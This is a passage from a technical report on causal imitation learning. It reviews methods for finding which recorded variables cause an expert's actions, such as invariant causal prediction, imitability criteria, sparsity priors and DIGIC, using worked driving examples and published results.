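s_{t+1} = 1.5 s_t − 0.5 s_{t−1} + e_t.

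The two pilots' flights have identical probabilities, whatever the distribution of e. An analyst therefore cannot tell from any amount of flight data which pilot is flying, even though position influences only one pilot's decisions.

In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) exclude such cases by assuming that noise at times k or more steps apart is independent. They acknowledge that k generally can't be verified from the data and that their additive model does not suit healthcare, where hidden influences typically act nonlinearly.

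Their framework also allows hidden variables that the expert can see. In one test, the expert sets airline ticket prices and knows the seasonal demand, which is not recorded, while unrecorded operating costs add noise. Their method came closest to the expert's performance, but when the noise lasted 20 steps, it did little better than a version that ignored the hidden demand. The method learns the expert's average action given the recorded history. For the listening driver, this average is 0.68 when the nearby cars pull over, which correctly predicts the action from the log but does not correctly identify its cause.

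### Whether imitation is possible

Given a causal graph that includes where hidden variables act, Zhang and colleagues ask instead whether an imitator with access to only some of the variables can achieve the same distribution of rewards as the expert, even though the rewards are not recorded. The expert's performance is "imitable" if this is possible for every system that fits the graph.

Zhang and colleagues first delete the arrows that leave the action. They then call a set of variables admissible if the imitator can observe all of them and the set blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward. They prove that imitation is possible exactly when an admissible set exists, and that the imitator can then copy the expert's action probabilities given that set.

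In the siren example, the reward might be whether the ambulance gets through. A path then runs from the action back to the siren and on to the reward, and imitation is impossible because the imitator can't observe anything that blocks this path. If the reward instead depends only on whether the car moves in step with its neighbours, the path from the siren to the reward runs through the nearby cars, so knowing what they do blocks it. An imitator that pulls over with probability 0.68 when the nearby cars do, and 0.006 when they don't, performs exactly as well as the driver who hears the siren.

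This imitator's inputs should include the nearby cars, even though they never influenced the expert. An admissible set can also omit a real cause of the expert's actions. Determining whether the expert can be imitated therefore does not identify S. Applying the criterion also requires the analyst to supply the causal graph. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) likewise assumes that the learner already knows the graph.

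*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the criterion to a series of actions, each with its own admissible set. These sets grow with time, so a task of a thousand steps becomes unmanageable. Tagor and colleagues assume that influences reach back at most k steps and that the causal structure is the same at every step. They prove that an analyst can then solve the problem for k + 1 steps and reuse the solution, shifted in time, across the whole task.

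In the main example, an ant-like robot finds its way through a maze in an unrecorded wind. The expert receives the direction its body is facing, while the imitator instead receives a compass reading that depends on both that direction and the wind. A second task replaces the ant with a humanoid and the compass with a vibration sensor that responds to hidden tremors. The table gives success rates in percent.

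| Task | Expert | Cloning with the sensor | Cloning without it | Best method without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Leaving out the sensor made a huge difference for the ant and a smaller one for the humanoid in the medium maze. In the large humanoid maze, even the expert usually failed, so the differences mean little. For the three algorithms whose training curves Tagor and colleagues show, versions with and without the sensor earned similar returns during training and diverged only when the hidden conditions changed.

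The criterion excludes the compass because the researchers supplied a graph with no arrow leaving it. The algorithm did not discover that the compass was a nuisance variable. A full-conditional test on the demonstrations would probably accept the compass, because it carries information about the hidden direction. The criterion is not strictly satisfied here, since the missing direction still affects the expert's actions, and Tagor and colleagues rely on the remaining variables to give a good approximation.

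More detailed causal knowledge can make imitation possible in more cases. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, consider a driving record that omits speed limits. In heavy traffic the driver's speed doesn't depend on the limit, so an imitator can match the driver there. They prove that deciding whether imitation is possible given such knowledge is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

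Copying an expert can go badly wrong when the learner does not know how often the hidden condition occurs. Suppose a log records only that a driver pulled over on 10 percent of occasions. There may have been sirens on 10 percent of occasions, with the driver pulling over for every one, or sirens on 90 percent, with the driver pulling over only when there was none. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the hidden condition does not affect how the state changes, that its frequency in the demonstrations is unknown, and that it has at least as many values as there are actions. Two expert policies can then fit the same data even though, for some reward, one is optimal and the other is the worst possible.

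### Signs of a hidden cause

A record of states and actions can't by itself show whether the expert used unrecorded information. An expert who read the whole recorded history, and chose each action with the probability observed after that history, would leave the same record. But an unrecorded variable could also have influenced the states and determined every action. *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) makes the same point about hidden variables in general, and lists the additional assumptions or data that existing tests use, such as restrictions on the graph, noise that isn't normally distributed, or data from several environments.

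Under such assumptions, passive data can show signs that the expert used unrecorded information. Under faithfulness, FCI may return a double-headed arrow. Swamy and colleagues prove that if past states are valid instruments, the clone's action minus the instrument-based policy's action equals the average hidden noise in that state. In the quadcopter example with two-step gusts, this difference is 0.25 s_t, so the wind biases the clone's actions most when the aircraft is far from the line. *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of flexible regression on nonlinear data from a single environment and treats a significant discrepancy as evidence of hidden confounding. No such comparison could help with the siren log, because the copying driver reproduces the log's probabilities exactly.

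Unexplained variation in the expert's actions may be ordinary policy noise, so it is not by itself a sign of unrecorded information. It becomes informative if it predicts something the expert could not have caused. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) uses this idea to test whether emergency-room doctors draw on information that a standard risk score lacks. If an expert's judgements help to predict outcomes beyond what all the recorded features predict, the expert must be using something else. In the siren example, the analyst could check whether an ambulance passed soon afterwards. Among steps in which the nearby cars pulled over, an ambulance would follow if the driver had pulled over too, and not otherwise. This pattern would show that the driver had unrecorded information, but the driver might still be watching the other cars as well.

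A conclusion that no expert would believe can be a sign that unrecorded information influenced the decisions. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) used three large intensive-care databases to estimate the effect of mechanical ventilation on patients who received it. In all three, ventilation appeared to increase deaths, even after adjusting for age, sex, a severity score and physiological measurements. They consider this a near-certain sign of hidden causes, since doctors ventilate patients for reasons that may not be recorded, such as visible difficulty breathing. This inference depends on medical knowledge, because someone who knew nothing about ventilators could take the same figures as evidence that ventilation causes deaths.

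To find the missing variables, Plečko and colleagues propose showing doctors pairs of patients who match on everything in the record, and asking why only one of the two was ventilated. This doesn't require changing anyone's treatment, but the doctors have to be available to answer.

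## Using differences between experts and environments

When nobody can question the expert, the analyst may still have records from several hospitals, cities or laboratories, and the differences between those places can partly substitute for an experiment. If the bulb behind a dashboard light burns out in one town, the log looks the same as if an experimenter had applied do(L = 0). The analyst can then compare how people drive with and without a working light.

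The comparison relies on the expert's policy staying the same when the environment changes. The probability of each action given its causes should not change with the light or the number of pedestrians.

### Testing every set of candidates

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction. The analyst first divides the data into environments, which are blocks recorded under different conditions. The analyst doesn't need to know what changed between them, as long as the changes didn't affect the policy or its noise. The method then has three steps.

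1. List every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty set.
2. For each subset M, test whether the action has the same distribution given M in every environment. With E for the environment, this is the test of A ⊥ E | X_M.
3. Keep the subsets that pass, and report the variables that belong to all of them.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, and Ŝ is the reported set, then

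P(Ŝ ⊆ S) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because the true set S is invariant, so it passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. If S passes, it is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection can contain only variables in S. Twenty variables require more than a million tests, but the analyst doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because the guarantee depends only on the test of S. The guarantee also doesn't require faithfulness or timestamps.

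For linear policies, Peters and colleagues suggest a quick version of step 2. The analyst fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) compares several tests for nonlinear systems and finds that a similar one, which compares the whole distribution of the errors, is quite robust. Shah and Peters' theorem shows that no such test can be valid without assumptions when the variables are continuous.

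### Two towns

A driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the way. The dashboard light is the pedestrian alert from the earlier example. In town 1, the light is on exactly when a pedestrian is in the way. In town 2, the bulb is broken and pedestrians are less common.

| Town | Pedestrian | Light | Share of the town's steps | Driver's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | On | 0.5 | Brakes |
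| 1 | No | Off | 0.5 | Drives on |
| 2 | Yes | Off | 0.2 | Brakes |
| 2 | No | Off | 0.8 | Drives on |

There are four subsets to test.

| Set | Probability of braking in town 1 | Probability of braking in town 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0.5 | 0.2 | Rejected |
| {light} | 0 when the light is off | 0.2 when the light is off | Rejected |
| {pedestrian} | 1 with a pedestrian, 0 without | 1 with a pedestrian, 0 without | Accepted |
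| {pedestrian, light} | 0 with no pedestrian and the light off | 0 with no pedestrian and the light off | Accepted |

In the last row, the towns share only one combination of values, so the analyst can compare only that one. The intersection of the two accepted sets is {pedestrian}, which is correct.

The result doesn't rule out the light as a second cause. A driver who brakes whenever there is a pedestrian or the light is on would produce the same records, because in both towns the light comes on only when there is a pedestrian.

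### Why the answer is often too small

A wrong set that passes can only remove variables from the answer. The empty set removes all of them, and it passes whenever the action has the same overall distribution in every environment. With a single environment it always passes, so the method reports no causes.

Having several environments may also not help if they differ in the wrong way. In the earlier example, the doctor's dose is A = R − W + ε, where the blood reading R is the patient's weight W plus an unrelated deviation D. If two hospitals differ only in how heavy their patients are, the dose is D + ε in both, so the empty set passes and the method finds no causes. If they differ in how much D varies, only {R, W} passes and the method finds both causes. The method may therefore miss true causes when their effects cancel, though its guarantee against false causes still holds.

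For linear systems with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method finds every cause if, for each candidate variable, there is an environment in which only that variable is shifted. One extra environment is also enough if the noise in every candidate variable changes at random there. If one cause is directly affected by all the others, shifting that cause alone is enough to find the whole set, except for parameter values with probability zero.

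Correlated variables cause more trouble in practice. Heinze-Deml and colleagues looked for the causes of national fertility rates among nine variables, using continents as environments. One accepted set contained only the mortality rate of children under five. The other two contained infant mortality and variables such as imports or education spending. The intersection of the three sets was empty, although each contained some measure of child mortality.

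They therefore also report defining sets. A defining set shares at least one variable with every accepted set, and no smaller part of it does. Infant mortality and under-five mortality form one, so if the record includes all the important causes, at least one of the two is a cause with high probability. It is similarly useful to know that a driver responds to either a pedestrian or its copy in the log.

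A small sample has the same effect as correlation, because it lets wrong sets pass. Peters and colleagues asked which of 13 attributes influenced whether 4,739 American pupils went on to earn a degree. They split their one data set by whether the pupil lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college. Of the 8,192 subsets of attributes, 1,565 passed. Only the pupil's achievement test score and whether the father lacked a degree had a clear effect in all of them. An analyst could split driving logs by date or weather in the same way, but the guarantee would not hold if the logs were split by the action or by anything the action affects.

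The method names few causes but makes few mistakes. In 100 simulated scenarios, it kept the rate of false causes at or below the intended 5 percent, while every rival reached 40 percent or more in some scenarios. It was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 scenarios, while a method that relies on noise not being normally distributed was best in 54. On yeast data, it predicted eight pairs of genes in which one affects the other, and experiments it had not used confirmed six. Random guessing would get about 9 percent right. The yeast result is sensitive to a cut-off for how well the model must fit, and with a looser cut-off only 9 of 21 pairs were correct.

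The number of subsets to test is another obstacle. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that finding invariant sets is computationally hard even in linear models, and proposes a faster estimator that needs extra assumptions. Peters and colleagues reduced the number of subsets by first narrowing the possible causes of each yeast gene to ten, then testing sets of up to three.

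### Pooling the records instead

In the two-town example, an analyst could have dropped the town labels and run the full-conditional test on the combined log. Town 1's log contains two of the four combinations of pedestrian and light, and the combined log contains three. The test accepts the pedestrian as a cause because, when the light is off, the driver brakes if and only if there is a pedestrian. It rejects the light because, when there is a pedestrian, the driver brakes whether the light is on or off.

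Suppose that the record contains all the causes, that no candidate is an effect of the action, and that the policy is the same everywhere. The following argument, made for this report, shows that with unlimited data, the full-conditional test on the pooled record finds every cause that invariant causal prediction finds. If the pooled test rejects X_i as a cause, then X_i adds no information about the action once the other variables are known. The environment adds none once the whole state is known, because the policy is the same everywhere. Given the other variables, X_i and the environment together therefore add no information, so the set of all variables except X_i is invariant. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the variables that are in every invariant set, so it leaves out X_i too.

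The full-conditional test can find every cause in one well-covered environment, where invariant causal prediction finds none. Merging environments widens coverage for the full-conditional test, but Peters and colleagues point out that it shrinks the set of causes that invariant causal prediction, their method, can identify, while increasing its statistical power.

Pooling helps only if the records overlap. The two towns share the state with no pedestrian and the light off. Xing and colleagues found much less overlap among 27 robot data sets that engineers commonly train on together, whose images form clearly separate clusters. They also derive how strongly a nuisance variable and a cause are tied when two data sets share no values of either. If each laboratory uses k camera viewpoints and k tasks in all combinations, all equally often, their formula gives a normalised mutual information of

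1 / (1 + log₂ k).

This value is 1 when each laboratory has a single viewpoint and task, and 0.25 when each has eight. The link between viewpoint and task weakens but never disappears, because the viewpoint always identifies the laboratory, which narrows down the possible tasks.

### What invariance adds when a cause is hidden

The argument for pooling depended on the record containing all the causes. The listening driver, who pulls over for unrecorded sirens, and the copying driver, who follows the nearby cars, had identical logs.

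In a second district, sirens are just as common, but the nearby cars match the siren 80 percent of the time instead of 95. The probabilities of pulling over are as follows.

| Driver | Condition | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Overall | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Listening | Nearby cars pull over | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Copying | Overall | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Copying | Nearby cars pull over | 0.68 | 0.68 |

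The method reports no cause for the listening driver, because the empty set passes and {nearby cars} fails. It reports the cars for the copying driver, because the empty set fails and {nearby cars} passes. Two districts are therefore enough to distinguish the drivers, whereas we could not distinguish them with any amount of data from district 1 alone. A full-conditional test on the pooled log would still accept the cars for both drivers.

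The district is an instrument here, like the lane-closure sign in the earlier example. If sirens were also more common in district 2, say in 30 percent of steps, and the cars' behavior matched the siren 95 percent of the time, the listening driver would pull over in 30 percent of all steps and in 89 percent of the steps where the cars pull over. Both sets would then fail, and the method would again report nothing. When every set fails, an analyst should suspect a hidden cause or a change of policy.

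The basic test would usually fail too if the driver both listened and watched the cars, since no set would be invariant. For linear policies with an additive hidden influence, Peters and colleagues give a modified test that can handle this case. It searches for weights that give the prediction errors the same distribution in every environment, without requiring those errors to be independent of the causes. The guarantee against false causes still holds, but the search for weights is much slower.

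Hidden causes can also make the basic method report the wrong variable. Suppose a walk signal sends pedestrians into the road, a siren keeps them out of it, and the driver brakes for both pedestrians and sirens. Two towns differ in how often the walk signal is on, and neither log records sirens. The set {pedestrian} fails because, among steps with a pedestrian, the signal's state gives information about the siren. {signal} and {signal, pedestrian} both pass, so the method reports their intersection, the signal, which the driver never looks at. Peters and colleagues prove that under faithfulness such mistakes are limited to indirect causes. They consider these mistakes not too severe, but the answer is still wrong for an analyst who wants to know what the driver watches.

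### Invariant causal imitation learning

Cameras and monitors produce too many numbers for a search through subsets. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, instead train neural networks to divide each observation into two parts. One part, s, is supposed to contain the causes of the expert's action, and the other contains nuisance information that may behave differently in each environment. The cloned policy receives only s. Training combines five goals:

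- s should predict the expert's action
- a classifier that sees s should be unable to tell which environment it came from
- the two parts together should predict the next observation
- the two parts should share as little information as possible
- the clone's actions should lead to states like those the expert visits.

The second goal uses a different kind of invariance from the one in the two-town example. Bica and colleagues assume that the causes have the same distribution in every environment and that only nuisance variables change. Under that assumption, the action also has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty set passes the invariance test and invariant causal prediction identifies no causes. The two towns violate this assumption. With equal amounts of data from each, a classifier that predicts town 1 when a pedestrian is present is right 71 percent of the time in those cases.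 Training would therefore push information about pedestrians out of s, even though pedestrians are the cause of the action.

They designed their experiments to satisfy the assumption. In three simulated control tasks, they added three nuisance variables to the state, each a copy of a real variable multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. The test environment used random factors between −1 and 1. In a fourth task, a video game, they rotated the picture instead. The method earned higher rewards in the test environments than the alternatives. In one task, they also removed each goal in turn, and removing the classifier goal had the largest effect.

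They also used hospital records to predict when doctors put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. Each of three environments had 2,000 patients. They added 20 columns to every record, and these columns matched the doctor's action with probability 0.1 or 0.2 in the training environments and 0.8 in the test environment. A clone that learned to do the opposite of these columns would perform badly in the test environment.

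| Method | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.783 |
| Cloning with an earlier invariance penalty | 0.791 |
| Best other method | 0.794 |
| Invariant causal imitation learning | 0.855 |

The improvement is clear, but it shows resistance to columns that the researchers generated from the action itself. An analyst with good timestamps would have recognized those columns as effects of the action and excluded them. The researchers also assume no hidden causes, which is doubtful for ventilation, where Plečko and colleagues found strong signs of unrecorded reasons for the doctors' actions. And s is a list of numbers computed by a network, so we can't tell from good predictions based on s which recorded measurements the doctors used.

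Comparing environments also can't expose a nuisance variable that behaves the same way in all of them. In *DIGIC*, Chen, Liang and Lin (2024) give an example with three variables and two environments. X_3 causes the action, X_2 is constant within each environment but differs between them, and X_1 is correlated with X_3 in the same way in both. Comparing the environments exposes X_2 as a nuisance variable, but not X_1. A conditional independence test within one environment removes X_1, because it gives no further information about the action once X_3 is known. Chen and colleagues therefore look for the causes within a single environment, and present this as a complement to methods that need several.

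Other work requires less from the analyst. Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues (*Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation*, 2024) train invariant representations without labels showing which environment each record came from. Lu, Hernández Lobato and Schoelkopf (*Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Generalization in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*) show that the representation is identifiable if the way environments change meets certain conditions.

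### When the experts do not share a policy

All of these methods assume one policy. Records from several places usually come from several people, who may differ in skill, habits or goals.

Differences in skill are enough to break invariance even when all the experts pay attention to the same things. If one driver misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and another misses 10 in 100, their probabilities of braking for a pedestrian are 0.99 and 0.90. With enough data, the invariance test rejects {pedestrian} and every other set of variables. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) drops the assumption of equal skill. It models each demonstrator's overall skill and how good each action was in the state where the demonstrator took it. However, its method is designed to recover the best policy, which might not use the same variables as the weaker demonstrators.

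Differences between experts' habits can make an irrelevant variable look like a cause. Suppose one driver brakes at every amber light and another never does. Neither pays attention to the radio, but the first has it on 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. In a pooled log with equal data from both, drivers brake at 90 percent of amber lights when the radio is on and 10 percent when it is off. The full-conditional test therefore accepts the radio as a cause, because the driver's identity is a hidden common cause of braking and the radio being on. Invariant causal prediction, with the drivers as environments, rejects every set of candidate causes and correctly returns none.

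It also fails if the first driver always has the radio on and the second never does. The drivers then have no radio value in common, so any set that includes the radio variable passes because there is nothing to compare. {amber} and the empty set still fail, so the intersection of the passing sets is {radio}. Any column that identifies the expert, such as a car model or a hospital code, can cause the same failure.

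Peters and colleagues suggest a more tolerant test for cases where only a few experts are unusual. If at most two of ten drivers follow a different policy, a set passes when it is invariant across at least one group of eight. An analyst discards the set only if it is rejected in all 45 such groups. More sets pass this test, so the method finds fewer causes.

Experts with different goals can give conflicting demonstrations, and collecting more data does not resolve the conflict. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) consider one driver who values speed and another who values safety. A policy cloned from their pooled data drives fast in some states and cautiously in others, which may serve neither aim. They prove that even with infinite data, such a policy can score lower than another policy on every objective at once, by a third of the highest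 possible score.

Their remedy is to train a separate clone for each expert, using all of that expert's data plus the other experts' data from states where no disagreement has been observed. The data needed from each expert then grows with the number of states where the experts differ, rather than with the total number of states. This is a good compromise for cloning but riskier for finding causes, because a state that only one driver visited counts as a state without disagreement. If the speedy driver supplied all the steps on dry roads and the cautious driver all those on wet roads, a difference in behaviour could come from the road or from the driver.

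The safest approach is to run the full-conditional test on each expert separately, or equivalently to hold the expert's identity fixed along with the other variables. Differences between experts then can't make a variable look like a cause when it isn't, but one expert's records can no longer make up for what is missing from another's.

Records from one town may not show what causes a driver's actions in the other. Suppose a different person drives in each town. The driver in town 2 brakes for pedestrians while the light is off, so the pedestrian is a cause of that driver's actions. The driver in town 1 might be following the light instead. Because the light and the pedestrian always agree in town 1, the records would be exactly the same as if both drivers watched the road. Even a single driver who moved between the towns could have relied on the light in town 1 and stopped doing so once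 the bulb broke.

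## Choosing among causal explanations by sparsity, from recorded variables to images

When several sets of causes fit the demonstrations equally well, an analyst can report all of them or choose one. Many methods choose the smallest set. In town 1, where the light and the pedestrian were perfectly correlated, such a method would reject the explanation that the driver watches both, but it couldn't determine whether the driver watches the light or the pedestrian.

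### A mask, a shared network and a penalty

De Haan and colleagues rejected the PC algorithm and proposed their own search for causes in passive data. They represent a candidate set of causes as a mask G, a list of n zeros and ones with a 1 for each variable that counts as a cause. Training a separate network for each of the 2^n masks would take far too long, so they train a single network for all of them. Its inputs are the state, with the masked-out variables set to zero, and the mask itself, which allows the network to distinguish a masked-out variable from one whose value happens to be zero.

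The scheme then treats the mask as the unknown in a Bayesian calculation. Before any data, its probability is

p(G) ∝ exp(−number of causes in G),

so each extra cause divides the probability by e, about 2.7. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, but the text describes a preference for fewer causes.) After the demonstrations, the probability of a mask is proportional to this prior times the probability that the network, using that mask, gives to the expert's actions.

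An exact calculation would have to visit every mask. Variational inference instead trains an adjustable distribution q over masks to approximate the answer, by maximising

E_q[log-probability of the expert's actions given G + log p(G)] + H(q).

The first term rewards fit and the second rewards small masks. H(q), the entropy of q, discourages concentrating probability on one mask when others do about as well.

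If q chose each mask entry independently, it would represent alternatives poorly. Suppose the record contains a pedestrian variable and an exact copy of it, so that a good small mask includes one or the other. With a separate fair coin toss for each entry, q would include both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. De Haan and colleagues therefore draw a random vector U first and let it set the probabilities of all the entries. One value of U can make the mask include the pedestrian variable and exclude the copy, and another can do the reverse. A further network is trained to recover U from the mask, which rewards q for making the mask depend on U.

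This scheme predicts the action from the current state alone, so deterministic dynamics don't make it fail as they did the test that conditions on the past. In MountainCar, position and velocity are enough to predict the expert's action. Adding the previous action doesn't improve the prediction and incurs a penalty of a factor of e.

De Haan and colleagues used q only as the starting point for a search that chose a mask by running policies. On MountainCar, q helped early in the search, but on Hopper, which has 14 variables, a uniform starting point did about as well. The scheme became hard to train as the number of variables grew, and they left it out of the Atari tests. None of these experiments measures how often q picks out the right causes without the search.

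### When the smallest set is the wrong one

The penalty for each cause is fixed, while the evidence grows with the length of the record. A cause that raises the log-probability of the actions by 0.001 per step offsets its penalty of 1 after 1,000 steps. With full coverage and enough data, the penalty therefore does no harm, because only one minimal sufficient set exists. When two sets fit equally well, the penalty decides between them, and the choice reflects the analyst's preference rather than evidence about the expert.

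*Causal Razors* (2023) connects this preference to Occam's razor and cites psychology experiments in which people also favoured explanations with fewer causes. The preference may be a sensible default, but experts don't necessarily make decisions in the way that can be described with the fewest variables.

Suppose a driver brakes when a pedestrian is in the way (P) and the car is moving (V). The log also contains a collision warning (W), which comes on exactly when both are true. Either {W} or {P, V} is enough to predict every action, so a driver who watches the road and ignores the warning produces the same log as one who responds only to the warning. The full-conditional test rejects all three variables, but one more test shows that together they carry information about braking. The analyst therefore knows that the log doesn't determine which variables are the causes.

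A sparsity prior gives a more definite answer. Once the log is long enough to rule out every set that fits imperfectly, an exact calculation with the prior above gives W a 0.84 probability of being a cause and P a 0.39 probability. More data of this kind will not change these probabilities, but doubling the penalty changes them to 0.90 and 0.20.

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) describes a similar failure in a simulation. The outcome had two causes and one effect, and the effect tracked the outcome with less noise than the causes did. Decision trees and set covering machines, which both look for short rules, always relied on the effect and failed to identify the causes. Using timestamps would rule out an effect of braking as a candidate cause of a driver's braking, but it wouldn't rule out a warning that summarizes the scene before the driver acts.

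Cancellation can cause the same mistake. *Robust Causal Estimation in the Large-Sample Limit without Strict Faithfulness* (2017) constructs a system whose coefficients happen to make a partial correlation zero. A model with fewer links then produces the same distribution, and methods that favour sparsity choose it over the true one.

The form of the penalty also affects which causes are selected. Many methods penalise the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty) instead of the number of causes, because it is easier to optimise. The choice can then depend on units. If a log contains a cue and a copy of it with values twice as large, the copy needs only half the weight, so the penalty selects the copy. A short list of causes may also be the result of a strong penalty, which can hide ties between variables. *Variational Garrote for Statistical Physics-based Sparse and Robust Variable Selection*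 (2025) reports that increasing sparsity encourages the selection of a single dominant variable even when several are equally relevant.

### Graphs that change during a trajectory

A doctor may attend to different measurements as a patient gets worse, and one graph for the whole stay would not show the change. *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Dynamic Causal Relations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains an imitator that produces a causal graph at every step. Fitting each graph separately would take too much data, so the method assumes that a trajectory passes through a few stages and learns one template graph per stage. A network uses the history to mix the templates, usually giving nearly all the weight to one. The imitator passes information between variables along the links of the resulting graph and predicts the action. An L1 penalty removes links, and another penalty prevents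 cycles.

The test of the graphs used simulated oscillators that influence one another through known links, with some of the oscillators designated as actions. The score is the probability that a true link ranks above an absent one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Oscillators | Fixed graph | Best alternative | Changing graph | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
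| 10 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The method recovers links much better than the alternatives when the graph is fixed, but its advantage shrinks when the graph changes. The researchers supplied the true number of templates, three. Results were stable for penalty weights between 0.00001 and 0.001, but weights above 0.1 deleted correct links and sharply reduced the score. An analyst working with real demonstrations doesn't know the true graph, so can't use it to tune the weight.

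They also trained the imitator on hospital records of antibacterial treatment, including those of 6,620 patients with sepsis. It predicted the sepsis treatments with 98.17 percent accuracy, compared with 98.18 percent for the same imitator without a graph. The graph therefore barely reduced accuracy, but nobody knows the true graph for these records, and doctors could help write rules for judging only a few cases.

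Zhao and colleagues say they are explaining the imitator, not discovering causal relations in the real world. Even as a description of the imitator, the graph can omit a cause. For example, if a driver checks the temperature gauge only when the oil lamp is lit, one template could contain an arrow from the gauge to the action and another could omit it, with the lamp determining which template applies. The lamp then affects the action, but neither graph has an arrow from the lamp to the action. Recovering S from such a model therefore requires adding whatever determines the choice of template.

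### Discovery from a single domain

Chen and colleagues proposed *DIGIC*, a method for inferring an action's causes from records of one environment, or domain, as a complement to comparing environments. It uses the moral graph, which is a causal graph with links added between any two variables that share an effect and the arrows' directions removed. If every candidate cause precedes the action, none can be its effect, so the action's neighbours in the moral graph are exactly its causes.

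For jointly normal variables, the inverse covariance matrix gives the moral graph, because its entry for two variables is zero exactly when they are independent given all the others. *DIGIC* therefore amounts to a full-conditional test of every variable at once. To handle other distributions, Chen and colleagues train a network to add transformed variables, hoping that the enlarged matrix will show the same pattern, but they have no proof that it will.

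Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the analyst has found the causes, that new domains differ from the old one only by interventions that leave the expert's policy unchanged, and that the causes take no values in a new domain that they didn't take in the old one. Under these assumptions, and given unlimited data, a clone that uses only the causes produces the same outcomes as the expert in every domain. The demonstrations need to cover only the causes' values, which is a much weaker requirement than full coverage of the state. But finding the causes depends on faithfulness, which Chen and colleagues defend with the measure-zero argument.

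*DIGIC* was tested on six simulated control tasks with two kinds of added nuisance variable, built as in Bica and colleagues' experiments. One was a label for the domain, and the other was a real state variable multiplied by a factor that differed between domains.

*DIGIC* rejected the label in all six tasks, which was easy because a label never varies in data from a single domain. It rejected only 6 of the 16 multiplied variables. Within one domain, each of these is an exact multiple of a real variable, so the two contain the same information and no test could identify the original. Chen and colleagues attribute the misses to strong correlation with the true causes, but an exact multiple also violates the faithfulness assumption.

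The clones still generally earned more reward in new domains than those trained by plain cloning or by de Haan and colleagues' method. But *DIGIC* had detected none of the multiplied variables in three of the tasks, so high reward is weak evidence that a method has found the causes.

### When the variables themselves are unknown

So far each candidate cause has been a column in a log. A camera image consists only of pixels, and no single pixel gives the position of the block. An analyst first has to learn latent variables, the unobserved quantities from which the image arises. A mask over the learned variables is useful only if they represent causes and nuisance variables separately.

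De Haan and colleagues showed this in MountainCar by rotating the three-number state, so that each new coordinate mixed position, velocity and the previous action. No mask could then remove the previous action and keep position and velocity. After a search with 20 queries to the expert, the average reward was −165 with the rotated state and −140 with the original. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) quotes the general principle that an L1 penalty works poorly when the truth is not sparse in the chosen variables.

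Images and actions alone don't tell the analyst which variables to choose. Suppose that s₁ is the position of a block, s₂ is the position of a tablecloth, and the robot moves by a = s₁ plus noise. Define

u₁ = s₁ + s₂ and u₂ = s₂.

The action is now u₁ − u₂ plus noise, so it depends on both new variables. A renderer that takes u₁ and u₂ can recover the block's position by subtracting one from the other and draw exactly the same images. The two descriptions give every pair of image and action the same probability, so more demonstrations cannot distinguish them. The same is true of any other invertible change of variables.

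Extra assumptions can make it possible to recover the latent variables. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) lists common ones, including dependence over time, sparsity, several environments and interventions. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) summarises a theorem based on sparsity, in which each latent variable depends on only a few past ones. If the pattern of links meets a certain condition, the analyst can recover all the variables, up to their order and a smooth, invertible transformation of each one. Ni describes another result in which influences among the latent variables change with an observed context and vanish in a reference context. These approaches try to recover the whole scene, so their conditions also apply to the tablecloth.

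### What CausalWAM proves

Cheng and colleagues try to recover only the part of the scene that causes the actions. A world action model is a network that predicts both how a scene will change and what the robot should do. It needs information about a tablecloth, for example, to predict the next image but not to choose the next movement. *CausalWAM* leaves image prediction unchanged and makes the action depend on as few latent variables as possible.

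The theory starts from two equations,

o = f(s)
a = π(s, η),

where o is the image, s is a list of n latent variables and η is noise. The function f is invertible, so the image determines every latent variable. An action usually has several dimensions, such as movement along each axis and the opening of the gripper. Each dimension depends on some of the latent variables, meaning that its derivative with respect to them is not zero everywhere. The target is the set of latent variables on which at least one dimension depends.

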